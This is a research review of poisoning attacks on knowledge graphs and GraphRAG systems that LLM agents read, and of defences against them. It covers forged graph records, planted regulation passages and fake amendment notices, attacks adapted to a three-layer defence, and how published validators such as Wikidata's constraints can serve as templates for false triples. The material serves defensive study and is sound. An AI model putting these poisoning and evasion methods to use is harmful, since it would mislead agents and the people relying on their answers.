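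Querying a graph again doesn't help an agent catch a false record. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents wrong results from their tools. Retrying helped if only one result was wrong, but when the error was repeated, agents adopted the wrong answer even after checking. A false record in a graph is like the repeated error, because every query that matches the record returns it.

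### Comparing the graph with the code

The most successful check gave the agent a second tool, which searched the company's source code and reported that the cleaning function wasn't there. In ten trials each, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false claim. GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of its eight valid trials. Agents usually pointed out the conflict between the two sources and recommended further investigation, without deciding which source was right. This is useful in a security review because it brings the conflict to someone who can read the code.

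The evidence is thin, with only 28 valid trials, and the code search gave an unambiguous answer. In an earlier test, the agent could compare the graph with the company's record of planned and completed work, which didn't mention the cleaning function. The agent reasoned that not every code change has an entry there and kept its false conclusion. A second source helped when it contradicted the graph, but not when it just had no entry. Many real databases are incomplete, so a missing entry will often be weak evidence.

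An attacker who knew about the code search could also plant a matching file in the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that this would be much harder, because changes to the code normally go through review and automatic tests and leave a permanent record of who made them. They didn't test such an attacker, but their argument is plausible because it relies on the attacker needing a second kind of access, not on the agent spotting a good forgery.

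A code search would probably also expose a false property if the agent read the function instead of only checking that it existed, but the researchers tried cross-checking only on new nodes. They suggest, but did not test, comparing each change in a security property with the code's history. If the graph records that somebody fixed a function, the history should contain a corresponding change to its code.

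### Limiting who can write

Read-only access stops the attack earlier. If the agents' database connection can't make changes, nobody can use it to add a false function or alter a property, however convincing the forgery. This protection doesn't depend on the model and raises no false alarms. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues make it their main recommendation, although the claim that it eliminates this route is based on how permissions work, not on an experiment.

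It leaves open the other ways into the graph, including the software that imports new data. An attacker can plant false text for an extractor without a database login. Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), a talk announced for a November conference, argues that the database is the wrong place to defend an agent's memory, because the poisoning happens when software turns text into typed records.

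To cover those routes, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that each record carry a cryptographic signature linking it to its origin, such as a particular change in the source code. A changed property would then lack a valid signature, even if the rest of the node were authentic. They also want queries to return who created each record and when. All five attacks that added nodes used interactive sessions instead of the normal import, so this information would have distinguished the false records from the rest. The researchers didn't build either system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a defence for a text-built graph against an attacker who adapts to it.

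Signing records may not protect an agent when a program ranks them before the agent reads them. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that several users or agents write to. These memories often use the graph's edges to choose which records to retrieve, so one writer can add edges that push another writer's genuine but irrelevant record to the top. In the paper's example, an agent must pay whichever of two authors was born first. Six added edges bring up an unrelated passage, and the agent pays the wrong author, although every record it read was authentic.

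On one system, six such edges changed the selection for up to half of the queries it answered through its graph. Discarding every selected record close to a suspicious edge reduced the share of attacked queries that kept the right record from 50 to 17 per cent, because the attacker's edges ended next to genuine records and the filter removed those too. Fei and colleagues instead count a writer's edges only where they touch that writer's own records. On a memory of conversations between two people, this kept the right record selected as often as deleting the attacker's edges did, and it lost no useful records. The agents in *Oracle Poisoning* received every match instead of a ranked selection, so they would face this problem only if the system began to rank its results.

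## A defence tested against an attacker who knew it

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues proposed checking the origin of every record in a graph but didn't test the idea. Yingyan He tested a related check in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis dated November 2026. The thesis describes a three-layer defence and a separate attack designed to get past each layer.

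This single-author thesis tested one system with one language model and one country's regulations, so its figures may not hold elsewhere. But Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and tests before running the first attack, and several results went against the hypotheses.

The system is LightRAG, one of the GraphRAG programs that KEPo attacked. Here it answers questions about the UK's building regulations using two official documents. A language model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from the documents. Many of the rules specify a number, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, so it is easy to see when an attacker has replaced the right value with a false one.

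### Attacks on 150 values

Yingyan He wrote 150 questions, chose a false value for each and asked the system each question three times. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and wasn't a refusal. A question counted as lost if the attack succeeded in at least two of the three answers.

The text attack follows PoisonedRAG. Each planted passage repeats the question and then states the false value in the style of the official guidance. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. Even with only one planted passage, the system cited it every time. Adding more passages raised the planted share of the cited sources from about 22 to 42 per cent, and the attack succeeded more often.

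The graph attack adapts GRAGPoison, an attack by Liang and colleagues that uses competing relations. It picks an entity that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and plants text claiming that a rule about it applies in different circumstances. It succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions. Yingyan He had predicted it would do better than the text attack.

This doesn't show that graphs are harder to poison than text. The text attack alone succeeded on twenty questions and the graph attack alone on nine, a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The adapted attack also left out the claim that the false fact is newer, which was the most effective part of GRAGPoison's cover story.

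Yingyan He tested that claim separately with three fake amendment notices. All 18 of the system's answers repeated the false value and the claim that a 2026 amendment had replaced the old rule. One typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 text, then stated that the amendment had changed it to 900 mm. A builder who followed such an answer would use the false number, but none of the 18 counted as a successful attack because they still included the correct value, and the scoring rule marked many of them as correct.

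### The three layers

The origin filter works on the text chunks that LightRAG retrieves. It ranks them by a score:

score = α × similarity to the question + β × trust − γ × oddness

Trust depends on a list of approved documents, which records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each file. A chunk from a listed document with a matching hash gets a trust value of 2, and a chunk that can't be traced to the list gets −1. Oddness rises if a chunk nearly duplicates others or if only one of LightRAG's search methods ranks it highly. The model reads only the 20 chunks with the highest scores.

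The anchor table is an external check on the graph's relations, with 145 rows of values taken from the official text. Each row gives a subject, a relation, a comparison, a number and a unit. For example, a row could record that a certain stair must be at least 800 mm wide. When LightRAG retrieves a relation with the same subject, relation type and unit, the layer removes it if its number breaks the comparison. It would remove a relation giving the minimum as 700 mm. Read literally, the rule would keep one giving 900 mm, since 900 is at least 800, so it would catch false values that loosen a requirement but not those that tighten it.

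The table covers about half of the 150 questions. Many of the others have answers that can't be given as a number and a unit, such as lists and explanations.

The answer check runs after the language model writes its answer. A smaller model compares each sentence with the evidence the answer cites and decides whether the evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it, does both or does neither. Unless the evidence supports the sentence and nothing contradicts it, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

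### Refusals counted as successful defence

Yingyan He tested all eight combinations of the layers, from none to all three, against the graph attack on 72 poisoned questions and 78 unpoisoned ones. The tests did not include the text attack, which had done more damage. The table gives percentages, and refusals count as wrong answers in the last two columns.

| Layers in use | Attack succeeded | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Unpoisoned questions answered correctly |
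|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Origin filter | 2.3 | 0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Anchor table | 16.7 | 0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Filter and table | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Filter and answer check | 0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Table and answer check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 23.1 |

Before the experiment, Yingyan He had set a limit for the success rate that a good defence should allow:

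limit = the smaller of 10% and half the undefended rate = the smaller of 10% and 7.9% = 7.9%

Six of the seven defended combinations met this limit. Four of these six include the answer check, and they met the limit by refusing 69 to 80 per cent of the poisoned questions. A refusal contains no false value, so it counts the same as a correct answer in the attack's success rate. Refusing every question would therefore reduce the rate to zero, though the system would be useless.

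Every combination that included the answer check was 58 to 74 percentage points less accurate on unpoisoned questions than the undefended system. The check also made the filter look worse than it is. On its own, the filter raised the share of poisoned questions answered correctly by 43.5 points, but it added only 14.8 points when the answer check was already running, because the check kept withholding answers that the filter had made correct.

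The answer check didn't identify any of the false claims as false. In the main test, every refusal came from a sentence that the smaller model could neither confirm nor contradict. This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks and rarely found one that plainly supported it.

It also tended to approve wrong answers when the attacker had planted evidence for them. In tests without the origin filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed cited a planted passage. On average, the check assigned them higher confidence than the correct answers. This is to be expected, because the check measures whether the evidence supports the answer, and the attacker wrote the evidence.

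The scoring problem also occurs outside this thesis. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, studied defences for retrieval from plain text, using PoisonedRAG's planted passages and 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. They saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of with or without the poison and with or without the defence, to see what each defence changed.

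The TrustRAG defence filters suspicious passages and then weighs the rest against the model's own knowledge. On one benchmark, with one planted passage per question, 60 of the 100 responses contained the attacker's answer with or without the defence. TrustRAG had removed it from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 20 new cases and found that only six endorsed the false answer. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

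A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, and counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it. TrustRAG was the best defence tested under this scoring rule, though it had looked useless under another. It is unclear whether the system remained useful with TrustRAG, because the judge couldn't tell whether the answers to 147 of 200 ordinary questions were correct.

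Searching an answer for the attacker's words counts a rejection of the false claim as a successful attack. Yingyan He's rule makes the opposite error by counting an answer as correct if it gives the true value but calls it out of date. Neither error is visible in a success rate reported alone. The thesis recommends also reporting the share of refusals and the accuracy on ordinary questions, which would reveal the refusals but not the answers about fake amendments.

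### Three versions of the informed attack

The informed attacker could see some of the defence's files and some fields of the anchor table, and could query the defence a limited number of times. Yingyan He declared this access before running the attack and built three versions of the attack, one for each layer. All three start from the graph attack.

- The version against the origin filter rewrites the planted text to be more similar to the question and less odd.
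- The version against the anchor table moves the false value to a neighbouring quantity that the table doesn't cover. If the table had a row for the width of a stair but none for the width of its landing, the attacker could leave the stair alone and plant a false figure for the landing.
- The version against the answer check puts the false claim next to a sentence that supports it, so that the smaller model will find support for the claim in the evidence.

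The table shows how each version did with no defence, with all three layers and with the answer check alone. For comparison, the ordinary graph attack succeeded in 34 of 216 answers with no defence and in none with all three layers. The last column gives the number of answers the answer check let through, with the number for the ordinary attack on the same questions in brackets.

| Version built against | Questions it could attack | Successful answers, no defence | Successful answers, all layers | Questions won only by this version, answer check alone | Answers not refused, answer check alone |
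|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin filter | 71 | 26 of 213 | 0 of 213 | 1 | 18 of 213 (5) |
| Anchor table | 32 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 0 | 10 of 96 (3) |
| Answer check | 71 | 19 of 213 | 0 of 213 | 0 | 17 of 213 (5) |

None of the versions of the informed attack did better than the ordinary attack, even with no defence in place, and all of them failed completely under the full defence. Yingyan He had predicted that the informed attacker would regain some of the success lost to the defence, but the results did not support this. According to the thesis, they do not demonstrate robustness either, for reasons that differ from layer to layer.

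Knowing exactly how the origin filter worked didn't help the attacker, who could improve a passage's similarity and oddness but couldn't put it on the list of approved documents. The filter kept every planted chunk away from the language model. In one defended run of the ordinary attack, LightRAG retrieved about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question, and none of them was among the 2,876 chunks that reached the model.

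A filter that only looks for anomalies is easier to evade. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that refuse a question when the similarity scores of the retrieved passages follow an unusual pattern. On one benchmark, an attacker could evade two of these detectors by planting more passages. Each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. The system retrieved only five passages per question, so with five planted, there was little genuine text for them to stand out from.

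The test of the answer check was too weak to be conclusive. With only that check in use, the system answered about 2 per cent of the questions under the ordinary attack, leaving few answers in which an attack could succeed. A version of the attack would have had to succeed on at least five more questions than the ordinary attack for the difference to be statistically significant. The version built against the answer check got 12 more answers past it than the ordinary attack did. But the version built against the origin filter, which wasn't in use, got 13 more past it on the same questions, so the gain can't be attributed to the supporting sentences.

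This attacker was also less adaptive than planned. Yingyan He had intended the program that wrote the passages to use the answer check and revise them until they passed. The check ran on all 355 planted passages, but its results never went back to the program, so each passage was a first attempt. An attacker who could try again after each rejection might do better.

### The missing test of the anchor table

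The thesis reports no test of the anchor table alone against the version of the attack designed to avoid it. That version was run against no defence, all three layers, and the answer check alone, so the table was in use only in the three-layer run. In that run, the origin filter removed every planted chunk before it reached the language model. The filter removes any unlisted document, whatever it states, so the planted text would have been removed with or without the table, and the zero in that column is evidence only about the filter.

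The table on its own faced only the ordinary graph attack, whose author had not tried to avoid it, and it didn't help. The attack succeeded in 36 of 216 answers with the table and in 34 without it. The thesis gives three reasons:

- The table has no row for about half of the questions.
- The attack made a false claim about where a rule applies, which contradicts no number in the table.
- The layer removes relations from the graph but leaves the text chunks in place, so the system still cited about 98 per cent of the planted passages.

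The last of these would have defeated even a complete table, because removing the matching relation from the graph does not hide the false claim if the language model can still read it in a retrieved passage.

The ordinary attack already got through, so an attacker who knew about the table had no need to adapt to it. The adapted attack could not be used on 40 of the 72 questions, because the graph had no uncovered neighbouring quantity to falsify. On the remaining 32, the false value replaced the right one in only one of 96 answers. This is to be expected if the test asked about the original quantity, because a false figure for a landing is unlikely to change a model's answer about the stair.

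The test was too small to show that the table limited the attacker by forcing the false value onto something nobody had asked about. On the 32 questions that this version of the attack could target, the ordinary attack succeeded on two more, which could easily be chance. The test also didn't measure whether the system would now give a wrong answer about the neighbouring quantity, which is the harm that such an attacker could still do.

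A proper test would use the anchor table without the other layers and withhold the planted text chunks, so that the false value could reach the model only through the graph. It would compare an attack that contradicts the table's numbers with one that avoids them, and include questions about both the original and neighbouring quantities. The thesis shows that this table didn't stop an uninformed attacker, but not how much a table with better coverage would restrict an informed one.

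### Poison in the graph's descriptions

The origin filter removed every planted chunk but didn't stop the attack entirely. With only the filter in use, the attacker's value still replaced the right one in 5 of 216 answers. None of those answers cited a planted chunk, and the same error never occurred in 450 answers from the unpoisoned system.

The false claims reached the answering model through the graph. LightRAG gives the model its extracted descriptions of entities and relations as well as the text chunks. It merges descriptions from different documents without recording where each came from, so the origin filter cannot check them against its list. The anchor table removes relations whose numbers contradict it, and the answer check looks at evidence the answer cites, but no layer inspects the descriptions themselves.

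Yingyan He recorded everything the model read for two of these questions, three times each. The planted claim was in the descriptions all six times and never in the text chunks. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. The low success rate against the filter suggests that the attack seldom worked by this route alone, but nobody had designed the planted text to use that route.

None of the three versions of the informed attack targeted the descriptions either. Yingyan He discovered the gap only after running the main tests. An attacker who knew about it would write text to survive extraction, as GRAGPoison and KEPo do, and wouldn't care whether the original chunk was later filtered out. The zero under full defence therefore doesn't cover the most promising attack on this system. Fei and colleagues found a similar gap in agents' graph memories.

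The same gap let genuine information through. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depend on it. The table shows how many were answered correctly, with the origin filter always on.

| The amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index, but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

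The filter seems to do no harm here, even when it wrongly treats a genuine document as suspect. It blocked the amendment's text chunks, as intended, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher could trace it. The poison could get through the same way, which is why the filter was not fully effective against it.

The filter's effect on accuracy also depended on which search it used to measure oddness. On the unpoisoned index, a version that used one of LightRAG's graph searches lost no accuracy, while a version that used a different search lost 32 points. The better version only just met the standard set in advance, because the tests could only rule out a loss of more than 4.6 points and the limit was 5.

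Yingyan He recommends checking a document's origin before LightRAG indexes it, so that an unlisted document never contributes a description. That should close this route, though the thesis doesn't test it. The check would also keep out the genuine amendment, which was saved by accident, until somebody approved it. Until then, the system would answer 3 of the 20 questions correctly, as in the first row of the table.

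## Does a known check give the attacker a template?

In Yingyan He's work, an informed attacker could see how the origin filter scored passages but still couldn't get a planted passage past it, because rewording a document doesn't put it on the approved list. Knowing about a type check is far more useful, because an attacker who knows that a graph accepts only cities as birthplaces can submit the wrong city. If most checks work like type checks, maintainers who publish their checks or use predictable ones give attackers a template for false triples that will pass.

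This worry depends on four premises:

1. A check divides triples into those it accepts and those it rejects.
2. Some of the triples it accepts are false.
3. An attacker can find out which triples it accepts.
4. Choosing a false triple from among them costs the attacker little.

If all four were true of a check, it would stop accidents and careless attackers but not a capable attacker who had studied it.

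### Accepted and rejected triples

A type check either passes or fails a triple, and the result stays the same unless somebody changes the schema or the recorded class of an entity. A rule check works the same way, as long as the rest of the graph doesn't change.

A plausibility check accepts some candidate facts and rejects others, but retraining changes where it draws the line, and an attacker can influence that change. For example, an attacker who moves Ana's embedding towards Madrid's in stages may eventually get the check to accept a birthplace it would have rejected at the start.

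Checks that learn what is normal from the graph have the same weakness. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to pick out a small core of a graph's triples and rebuild the rest from that core, using the entities' types and connections. Triples that the program cannot rebuild are probable errors. The method assumes that most recorded triples are correct, so a very large number of false ones could change what counts as normal, though the handful used in most targeted attacks probably couldn't.

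Language models and human reviewers have no fixed line between what they accept and reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the same false record in nearly every trial when asked a yes-or-no question, and in very few when asked an open one. An attacker can't calculate in advance what a model or reviewer will accept, though a well-made forgery is more likely to pass.

Most validators also judge triples one at a time. If a validator judged edits together, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable groups of edits would be harder to describe and probably harder for an attacker to stay within.

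### False triples that pass

Sun and colleagues define the errors they look for as triples whose types differ from the majority. A false triple with ordinary types isn't an error under this definition, so (Ana, born in, Porto) passes even if Ana was born elsewhere.

Their own example, from NELL-995, shows how far a type check can be from a test of truth. NELL-995 is an extract from a graph that a program built by reading the web. One of its triples gives control of News Corporation to an entity called Murdoch, which the graph classes as a city. The detector should flag this triple, although Rupert Murdoch did control the company for decades and only the classification is wrong. If the graph gave control to some other, correctly classified businessman, the triple would be false but would pass a type check.

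*RAG Safety* opens with a false triple of this kind. Adding a single link between Manchester and England leads a question-answering system to reply that *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in the United Kingdom. The film was shot in Massachusetts, but the added link looks normal because it connects a town to a country.

External checks also accept false triples wherever the outside source is wrong or has no entry. Only a complete and accurate source would accept none, so the second premise is true of practically every real check. The important difference between checks is which false triples they accept, as two calculations with invented numbers illustrate.

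Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, of which 500 are cities. An extractor gives Ana a wrong birthplace at random, so that each of the 9,999 entities other than the true city is equally likely. Of these, 499 are cities:

share of random errors that pass the type check = 499 / 9,999 ≈ 5%

The check catches the other 95 per cent, but it misses every attacker who picks one of the 499 wrong cities.

The validator could instead compare birthplaces with an official table that is accurate but covers only 40 per cent of the people in the graph. This would catch 40 per cent of random errors. It would never catch an attacker who knows whom the table covers and falsifies only other people's birthplaces. But the attacker could not falsify the birthplace of anyone in the table without being caught.

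| | Type check | Official table |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors caught | 95% | 40% |
| Informed attacker's triples caught | 0% | 0% |
| What the informed attacker has to give up | Birthplaces that aren't cities | Any false birthplace for 40% of people |

Against an informed attacker, the official table is a better defence than the type check, even though the detection rates in the first row favour the type check. The type check only requires a false fact to have the right types, so it rules out claims such as Ana being born in a style of music, which few attackers want to make. If the table covers Ana, though, an attacker who wants to change her birthplace has to corrupt the table or give up.

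An internal check can also limit which false facts an attacker can insert. Suppose 20 of the 500 cities are in Portugal, and the validator rejects any birthplace that conflicts with a recorded citizenship. Only 19 wrong birthplaces for Ana now pass, and the check catches 99.8 per cent of random errors. An informed attacker can still choose one of the 19 with no risk of rejection, but can no longer get Madrid recorded as her birthplace. This limit depends on Ana's recorded citizenship being true and on the maintainers rejecting conflicts, which would also exclude some true triples. There is no such limit for anyone whose citizenship isn't in the graph.

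### What secrecy would add

Keeping a check secret helps only if an attacker has no other way of working out what it accepts. If the check is on types, an attacker can work this out from the graph itself. Sun and colleagues found that only 0.05 per cent of possible combinations of head type, relation and tail type occur in FB15k-237, roughly 6,700 out of 13.3 million. A random guess would almost never produce a normal-looking triple, but a short program can list all 6,700 combinations from a copy of the graph, without the schema. ROAR and Scorpius both use filters of this kind. In NELL-995, each entity's name includes its type.

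Rules are almost as easy to recover. Betz and colleagues' attacker mined them from the training graph in 100 seconds. Secrecy seems to help more with embedding models. When ROAR's attacker trained the wrong type of substitute model, the attack lost most of its effect on vulnerability questions. That result doesn't show whether the attack's triples would pass a filter.

Hiding what an official table covers is also more useful than hiding a type check. An attacker who doesn't know which 40 per cent of people are in the table has a 60 per cent chance of getting one false birthplace through. The chance that five false birthplaces all get through is

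0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

if the people are chosen independently. This helps the maintainer only while the coverage stays hidden. If the validator announces its verdict at once, every attempt tells the attacker whether the table covers that person. The attacker may also be able to guess, for instance if the table is a public register of births in one region.

The attacker in *Oracle Poisoning* routinely gets this kind of feedback. After adding the false records, the attacker queries the graph to confirm that they appear in the results an agent would see.

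### Wikidata's published constraints

Wikidata's rules are fully public. Its volunteers attach constraints to properties, which is Wikidata's term for relations. One constraint limits a property to a single value, for example, and another requires two entries to link to each other. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, estimate that 99 per cent of Wikidata's properties have at least one constraint.

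Wikidata describes these constraints in ordinary language, which leaves some of them ambiguous. It also publishes lists of violations, but not the method that produces them. Ferranti and colleagues therefore wrote a precise query for each of the 32 types of constraint. Anyone can run these queries on Wikidata's public query service, although some of the most frequently violated constraints take too long to check there. The queries help editors find mistakes, but they also give an attacker an exact statement of each rule.

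An attacker can test edits in advance with OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning data and uploading it to Wikidata. OpenRefine's *Quality assurance for Wikibase uploads* explains that the program checks a batch of edits against many of the constraints before uploading them. It runs these checks before it fetches what each entry already contains, so it can't predict conflicts with existing facts. An attacker with one target can find such conflicts by reading the entry.

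Wikidata normally saves an edit that breaks a constraint and shows the user a warning, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Inform users about constraint violation*. Constraints come in three levels, from suggestions to mandatory ones, but the software enforces none of them. A developer's note on the same task, apparently from 2020, adds that the checks run only for logged-in users. Wikidata's help pages, as quoted in slides from Data Quality Days (2022), describe constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions".

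A user request on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Option to stop saving statements if there is constraint violations*, proposes that the software check selected constraints before saving and refuse an edit that breaks one. The tracker lists the request as open. Even this stricter version would include a button for saving the value anyway.

On Wikidata, a false triple can enter the graph whether or not it obeys the constraints, and obeying them only keeps it off the lists of violations. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* lists place of birth as a property that should generally have one value. But if sources disagree, the page advises editors to keep all the birthplaces and mark the most trustworthy one as preferred. An attacker who adds Porto as a second birthplace for someone listed as born in Lisbon would trigger a warning, but one who also cites a source for Porto could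 use this advice to defend the entry. The page was only a proposed guideline, and editors could still mark Porto as deprecated if they believed the source was wrong.

Keeping Wikidata's rules secret would hinder its users more than it would hinder attackers. Wikidata had more than 24,000 active users, including automated accounts, when Ferranti and colleagues described it, and those users need to know the rules to follow them and to fix other users' entries that break them. Secrecy would hinder an attacker very little, because thousands of existing entries already show what a normal birthplace looks like.

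### What passing costs the attacker

How much a check limits an attacker depends mostly on the attacker's goal. It does little to limit one who will accept any wrong answer. In the method of Wang and colleagues, graph owners plant false triples to spoil stolen copies. The method generates plausible candidates, then keeps the ones that most distort a language model's answers. Picking candidates at random instead made the harm only 10 to 15 per cent lower. One false item per selected entity spoiled over 94 per cent of the answers that had been right.

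The anchor table in Yingyan He's thesis seems to catch false values only when they loosen a rule, so an attacker who knew this could tighten rules instead. The thesis tested looser and tighter false values on the same questions, without the table, and they succeeded equally often. In ten pairs only the looser value succeeded, and in ten others only the tighter one did. An attacker who would accept any wrong number could therefore have switched to tighter values without succeeding less often. Switching would not have helped an attacker who wanted a looser rule, such as one allowing narrower stairs.

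Passing a type check may take no extra effort, since the attacker in *RAG Safety* already needed wrong answers of the right type to convince the language model. Planted text that reads normally is also easy to produce. Chen and colleagues found that a fairly small language model, Qwen3-14B, could write planted histories about as effective as those from larger models.

Plausibility checks hinder an attacker more, at least one who wants a particular false answer. CRIAGE's formula and Memariani and colleagues' experiments both suggest that plausible additions do less damage, and Scorpius has to trade off influence against concealment. To compensate for weaker triples, an attacker may have to add more of them or build a longer chain.

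Several different checks are harder to pass than one. When Wang and colleagues used only one of their two ways of making false triples, the share that survived the strongest detectors fell as low as 60.2 per cent. With both, at least 80 per cent survived every detector, but an attacker would have to develop both techniques.

Few studies directly test whether having to pass a check weakens an attack by running the attack with and without that requirement. Yingyan He's study comes closest. With no defence in place, the versions built to get past the origin filter and the answer check succeeded less often than the ordinary graph attack. Some of this difference could be chance, but it suggests that adapting an attack to a check can weaken the attack.

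### Which attacks faced a validator

The table sorts the attacks by which checks their false triples satisfied by design and by whether anyone then ran a validator on those triples. Defences that examine only text or final answers don't count as validators.

| Attack | Checks satisfied by design | Validator run on the triples? | Did the attacker know it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CRIAGE, Memariani and colleagues | None | No | – | Not measured |
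| Bhardwaj and colleagues' decoys | Patterns such as symmetry, but not types | No | – | Not measured |
| MaSS | Domain and range of each relation | None mentioned in the abstract | – | Not measured |
| ROAR | Categories that suit the relation | Yes, a plausibility filter | No | Attack weakened, but accuracy on other questions fell almost as much |
| *RAG Safety* | Existing entities and relations only | No | – | Not measured |
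| Wang and colleagues | High plausibility scores, or a real entity's connections | Yes, four detectors | No | Detectors found 3.3 to 19.8% |
| Scorpius | Type combinations found in the graph, and plausibility | Yes, at three levels of strictness | Yes | Strictest level held the attack back but removed many real links |
| GRAGPoison and KEPo | None | No | – | Not measured |
| *Oracle Poisoning* | Schema and naming style | Yes, a search of the source code | No | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0 and 25% |
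| LoSA | No false triples to check | No | – | Not measured |
| Yingyan He's informed attack | One version for each layer of the defence | Yes, three layers | In part | No success under the full defence, as with the ordinary attack |

Many of these studies describe their attacks as stealthy but usually don't measure detection. Zhang, Memariani and their colleagues relied on making few edits. Sharma and colleagues describe this as the usual setup, in which the attacker tries to change the target's plausibility score as much as possible with as few edits as possible. But a validator that checks every triple on arrival would reject a badly typed one, however few edits the attacker made.

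In MaSS and LoSA, an attack counts as stealthy if the system still answers other questions normally, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that avoiding new entities and relations would help. None of this measures whether a check would flag the edits.

The attacker knew something about the validator in only two rows. Both tests found that a known check can still hold an attacker back. The internal check that Scorpius faced made a large difference only at its strictest level, which also removed true triples. This supports the worry that a known check gives the attacker a template, for any internal check loose enough to leave true triples alone. Yingyan He's origin filter kept working with little downside because it didn't depend on what a document contained.

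A defence tested only against unprepared attackers may do much worse against a prepared one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cut attack success from 79 to 1 per cent with three layers of checks on retrieved text, but had a negative result when tested against an adaptive attacker.

### What a known check still stops

Most errors in knowledge graphs are accidents, not attacks designed to pass a check. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26 per cent of the triples in NELL, roughly 600,000, are wrong. Detectors that look for broken rules or low plausibility scores can remove some of these errors, and publishing the rules does not make extraction errors harder to detect.

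The 95 per cent in the type-check example is still too optimistic for most real graphs. According to *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (2023), real errors come mainly from confusion between things with similar meanings. An extractor is more likely to mistake Lisbon for Porto than for a style of music, and a type check would miss the Porto mistake whether it was accidental or deliberate.

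Known checks also stop crude attacks, including several published ones in their original form. A strict type check should catch many of the triples added by CRIAGE and by Betz and colleagues, and the models in *Oracle Poisoning* rejected the forgeries with suspicious names. The attackers could probably have redesigned these attacks to pass, but they would have had fewer triples to choose from, and the attacks might have been less effective.

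Checks that limit which false facts can pass also leave the attacker fewer targets. A maintainer whose official table covers only part of a graph can choose which facts to cover first. If those are the facts that would do the most harm when falsified, such as drug doses or stair widths, then covering 40 per cent of the graph could protect much more than 40 per cent of what an attacker would want to change. Knowing which facts are covered doesn't weaken this protection, but it does direct the attacker towards the uncovered ones.

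### Error detectors and chosen errors

Researchers who build error detectors for graphs usually test them on artificial mistakes. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) presents a detector in which several language-model agents examine a triple from different angles. It was 0.73 per cent more accurate than the best earlier method on FB15K and 6.62 per cent more accurate on WN18RR, but these figures are for simulated noise and don't measure how well the detector would catch errors chosen to evade it.

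The 2023 study of error detection used harder cases. It made 5 per cent of the triples in two benchmark graphs false, in three ways. Some errors were random replacements, and others used entities with similar meanings. For the third kind, called "adversarial", the researchers trained TransE and replaced the right entity with a wrong one from the model's ten best predictions. An attacker with a substitute model might choose similar errors, but these weren't meant to cause any particular wrong answer or adjusted to avoid the detector under test.

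Wang and colleagues' study is the closest recent work, because it ran four detectors on false triples chosen both to look plausible and to do damage. In their study, though, the person running the detectors is a thief rather than the graph's maintainer. The best result came from TransE, which found 19.8 per cent of the false triples after training on the clean graph. Wang and colleagues consider this test unrealistically hard on their method because a thief would never have the clean graph. A maintainer defending a graph against poisoning often would have one, as a copy from before the edits. The figure may therefore be a better guide to a maintainer's chances than to a thief's, though it is unknown how many true triples were wrongly flagged.

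The owners in that study didn't adapt their triples to the detectors either. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown an attacker a graph error detector and measured how many false triples chosen with that knowledge got past it. Yingyan He's attacker saw part of the anchor table, but the table was never tested against that attacker without the origin filter in front of it.
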